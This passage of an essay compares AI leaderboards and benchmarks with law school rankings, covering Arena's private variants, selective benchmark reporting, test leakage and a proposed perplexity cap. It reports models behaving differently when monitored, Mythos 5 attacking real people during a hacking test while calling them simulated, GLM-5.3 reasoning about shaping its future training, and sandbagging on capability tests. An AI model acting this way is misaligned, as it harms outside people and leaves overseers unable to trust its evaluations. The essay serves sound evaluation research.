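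A fall of 30 places is far too large to be due to chance. Voters preferred the experimental version, whose answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. One of Meta's private variants, labelled "spider", illustrates the style. When Singh and colleagues asked it to identify itself, its answer ran to two paragraphs and included the phrases "a refreshingly direct question" and "no fluff". Most of Meta's other variants answered in a few words.

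The Arena score was real, but it belonged to a different model from the one released. The closest law school equivalent is probably a school that reports test scores for a class it didn't enrol. Arena now requires a provider that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

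### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, and let no provider withdraw one | Not adopted. Providers receive the results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
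| Limit the number of private variants per provider | Not adopted. Every provider may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Set clear rules for retiring models, applied evenly to open and proprietary ones | Partly adopted. Arena gives examples of reasons but sets no quotas |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena may favour new and leading ones |
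| Disclose all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Partly adopted. Arena keeps a public list of retired models but promises none of private variants |

The most useful change is that Arena now marks the launch score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had planned to do this only when the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to wait for 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but sets no specific number of votes.

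This deals fairly well with lucky scores if readers notice the label on launch day. It doesn't stop a developer from testing 27 different styles and releasing the one voters like best, which Arena still allows. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

### Gaming, effort and good answers

Gaming has the best evidence of the three effects that Espeland and Sauder describe. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises a model's rank without improving the model. The advantage is modest and temporary, but it is large enough to move a model past several rivals. Maverick is a more serious case because customers could not download the model that earned the score.

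There is some evidence that Arena influences what developers regard as a good answer. Meta tuned a model to voters' taste, and Arena treats a lasting rise in votes as proof of a better model. But people objected to the Maverick episode partly because they still had other ideas of what a good model does. The episode would have caused less trouble if everyone had accepted that chatty answers were good because voters preferred them, much as the ranking of language schools came to define a good school in the invented example of Alder and Birch. Arena itself now measures factual accuracy as well as voters' preferences, and in October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, as HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports. The index covers, among other things, whether models falsely claim to have finished a task.

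The evidence is weakest for reallocation of effort. Building 27 variants takes work, and developers pay Arena large sums, but neither fact shows how they would otherwise have used the time and money. Espeland and Sauder, by contrast, could cite changes in law schools' scholarship budgets and staff time.

The closest parallel to their interviews is a much smaller study. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, all students or postdoctoral researchers. Most distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, and they preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. Researchers in language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in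 human-computer interaction, systems and privacy reported none. The interviewees choose among finished models, so the study cannot show whether Arena has redirected work inside Meta, Google or OpenAI. That would require interviews with the staff who decide what to train and which version to release.

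## Benchmark scores: what developers chase and how models respond

AI researchers were competing on shared tests long before Arena opened. In machine learning, beating the best previous score became the usual way to show that an idea was good, so the choice of test influenced which ideas researchers pursued. Benchmarks may have shaped AI research much as the US News rankings shaped law schools.

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace AI benchmarking to programs that read handwriting. In the early 1960s, each laboratory tested its program on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people and tried other groups' methods on them. One method that had scored 78.4% in its inventors' tests scored 19.6% on the new data. Other laboratories asked for copies, which Highleyman posted for the cost of reproduction and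 shipping. He warned that the data made an incomplete and temporary standard, but it became the standard anyway. In the 1980s the US government promoted shared data and scoring across AI research, and in the 2000s Netflix offered a million dollars for the best recommendation algorithm on its own dataset.

A dataset often becomes a benchmark by accident. A team chooses it for convenience and its model does well, so later teams have to use the same data to show that their models are better. Researchers then borrow the dataset for other purposes. Orr and Kang cite Koch and colleagues' finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. This resembles what Espeland and Sauder call redefining work, because researchers come to treat the dataset as the whole task. But a history of datasets can't show which projects researchers gave up because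 the work wouldn't have earned a good score on any benchmark.

The analogy with law schools is weakest on three points: who controls the measure, how long it stays valid, and what kind of thing it measures.

### Developers choose what to report

AI developers choose which benchmark scores to announce, whereas law schools could not avoid the US News rankings. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model.

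Developers also choose how to describe what a benchmark measures, a freedom law schools hardly had with their median LSAT scores. Its creators describe LiveCodeBench as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

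This freedom makes it easy to look good without cheating. Suppose 11 equally good developers all ran all 231 benchmarks, and chance alone decided who came first on each. Each developer would come first on about 21 and could truthfully announce those wins. Testing many private variants on Arena gives a similar advantage, except that there the developer picks the best variant instead of the best test. Baack and colleagues don't show that developers chose their benchmarks this way, and some of the variety has innocent reasons. For example, a company with a video model needs different tests from one with a coding model.

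Despite the figure of 63.2%, the announcements share a common core of benchmarks. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. At least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning appeared in 74.5%. A developer that left all of these out would probably be asked why. Developers are therefore still under pressure to report a few well-known scores, and are mostly free only in choosing which others to add.

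Having a choice of benchmarks probably weakens the influence of any one of them and shifts some of the reaction into selective reporting. It's less clear whether choice reduces the effect on the models themselves. Baack and colleagues studied announcements, which are advertising, and developers run many other tests internally. A company might train for a benchmark and never mention it, or mention one that it barely considered during training. The study also covers a single year, so it can't show whether developers are becoming less alike.

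Industry writes many of the tests, which gives developers another kind of control that law schools lacked under the US News rankings. People in industry made up 43.9% of the authors of the benchmarks in the study and 49.3% for those published in 2025, though not all of them work for companies whose models the tests rank.

Criticism of a test seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. For about 29% of the text-only questions it reviewed, published evidence directly contradicted the official answers. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that review. Similarly, the deans who despised the US News method still advertised a good rank.

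### Worn-out tests and fresh ones

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum, but researchers can replace them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a typical case. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and the newsletter reports that AI companies have stopped publishing their MMLU results. Baack and colleagues still rank MMLU tenth in popularity for 2025, but it was first among fully open-source models and 35th among closed ones.

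A test can also fail because its questions leak into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, was the fourth most popular benchmark for closed models in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI said that it had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI, one of the companies that the benchmark measured, rejected it within about a year of its greatest popularity, whereas law schools complained about US News for decades before it rewrote its formula.

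The usual check for leakage is to test a model on fresh items held out from training. Orr and Kang report that Bledsoe trained a program on characters from 40 of the writers in the handwriting data and tested it on the other ten, probably the first documented split of this kind. But a published test set stays fresh only for a while, because researchers repeatedly use it to decide which models to keep.

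Tests with new questions have found that some benchmark scores are inflated. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little sign of inflated scores.

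In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven real progress and that the order of models is often reliable even when the scores are not. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark whose test set researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new version of that test set. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but their order stayed nearly the same, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of competition had done little to spoil the old test.

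These two results are compatible. A leaderboard's ranking holds if every score is too high by a similar amount, as happened with ImageNet, but becomes unreliable if only some developers' scores are inflated. If one model scores 80% on the old questions and loses 8 points on fresh ones, it drops below a rival that scores 76% on both. Leakage is probably more uneven for language models than it was for ImageNet, because each company trains on a different huge collection of text. Hardt's defence is therefore strong for large gaps between models but weaker for the small gaps that decide which model is first.

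Held-out tests also can't show whether they measure the right skill, however secure they are. Fresh questions of the same kind show only whether a model has learned the skill being tested. A fresh writing test revealed no problem at Birch, the invented language school, even though it had given up teaching conversation.

Some AI benchmarks have this problem. Baack and colleagues examined five popular tests that their creators present as measures of broad knowledge or reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics and only 9% humanities and social science, while GPQA Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology. If developers and customers come to treat these tests as measures of general intelligence, a model that improves at science will seem more intelligent in general. Testing it on newer science questions would confirm that it had improved at science but would not correct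 this misunderstanding.

### What a model can notice about a test

A law school reacts to its rank because people there read it and worry about it. To train a model, by contrast, the developer runs it on examples, scores its output, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make better-scoring output more likely. This doesn't require the model to have any concept of a benchmark. Under Michelson's criterion, the effect has to pass through awareness, so the developer is reacting but the model is not.

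That distinction was clearer a few years ago. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about the test itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

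The 96% figure measures only how often the model noticed that it might be in a test. A model can consider that possibility, dismiss it and carry on as before. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 96% of ordinary cases too, the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use, and good behaviour in tests would be better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. To show that awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to compare how the model behaves on the same task with and without signs of a test.

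There is some evidence of such changes. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Campbell raised a similar concern in 1957.

An accident at AISI shows why a model's own remarks about testing are a poor guide to its motives. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An honest mistake probably doesn't explain all of these attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it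 said an attack would harm real people.

Mythos 5's belief that it was in a test therefore can't fully explain what it did, and may sometimes have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

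A report from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, comes closer to Espeland and Sauder's account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that this Chinese model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. It did so without being prompted, on tasks that did not mention training. For example, in deciding what to do, it took into account that a bad action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later.

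GLM-5.3 sometimes went beyond recognising a test and considered the consequences of its score, much as law school staff consider next year's rank. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well in training so that its goals would not be changed, then pursuing them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, because models trained this way learn to think about how to earn the reward. If so, ordinary training to raise scores can produce a model that reasons about how it is scored.

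### When a low score becomes the goal

All the measures so far give organisations a reason to score high. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one that could do the opposite. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that later that month OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up.

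Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each of N tokens (words or parts of words) in a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity follows from it:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better, so capping a model's capability means setting a minimum perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect this measurement.

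Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's loss figures. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can very easily make it look worse, and limiting it would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning.

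OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed most of the progress made in that time.

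The second drawback follows from the formula. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it always gives half its probability to a symbol that never occurs in the test text. The probability of every correct token halves, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 20. Anyone who blocks the useless symbol gets the original model back. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the simpler example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one.

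An auditor would catch tricks as crude as these, but would find it harder to judge a developer that changes how it divides text into tokens, or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Either change might raise perplexity for good technical reasons. Almost any developer can make its model score badly on purpose, whereas raising a score dishonestly usually takes some work, as in the Arena cases.

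As a third drawback, Kaplan predicts reallocation, the effect for which the evidence from Arena was weakest. Companies would spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), discussing Anthropic's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these discoveries would pile up unused and allow a sudden jump if a company broke the limit or the limit was relaxed.

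Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity became more capable 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On that basis, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. But the estimate comes from a period without a cap, when companies could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would put more effort into the second stage, so the relationship might not hold, which is the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes. Ivanov says the result may not transfer to closed models or to a world with a cap.

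The proposal may still be useful. Pachocki acknowledges in the post that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture progress after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst gaming. They still think a cap would do more good than harm, because a flawed shared standard could be improved later. Their argument is persuasive if companies treat the cap as a first step, but much less so if agreeing to it lets them avoid stricter limits.

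Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover the gains that perplexity misses. But evaluation awareness can affect tests of finished models, while it probably doesn't affect perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a raw model gives to existing text. If a high score meant a delay, a developer would have less reason to look hard for a model's best performance, and a model that recognised the test might perform below its best. Larsen and colleagues want outside auditors to read the training code and data, and possibly to train models further to bring out hidden abilities. In the post, Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit.
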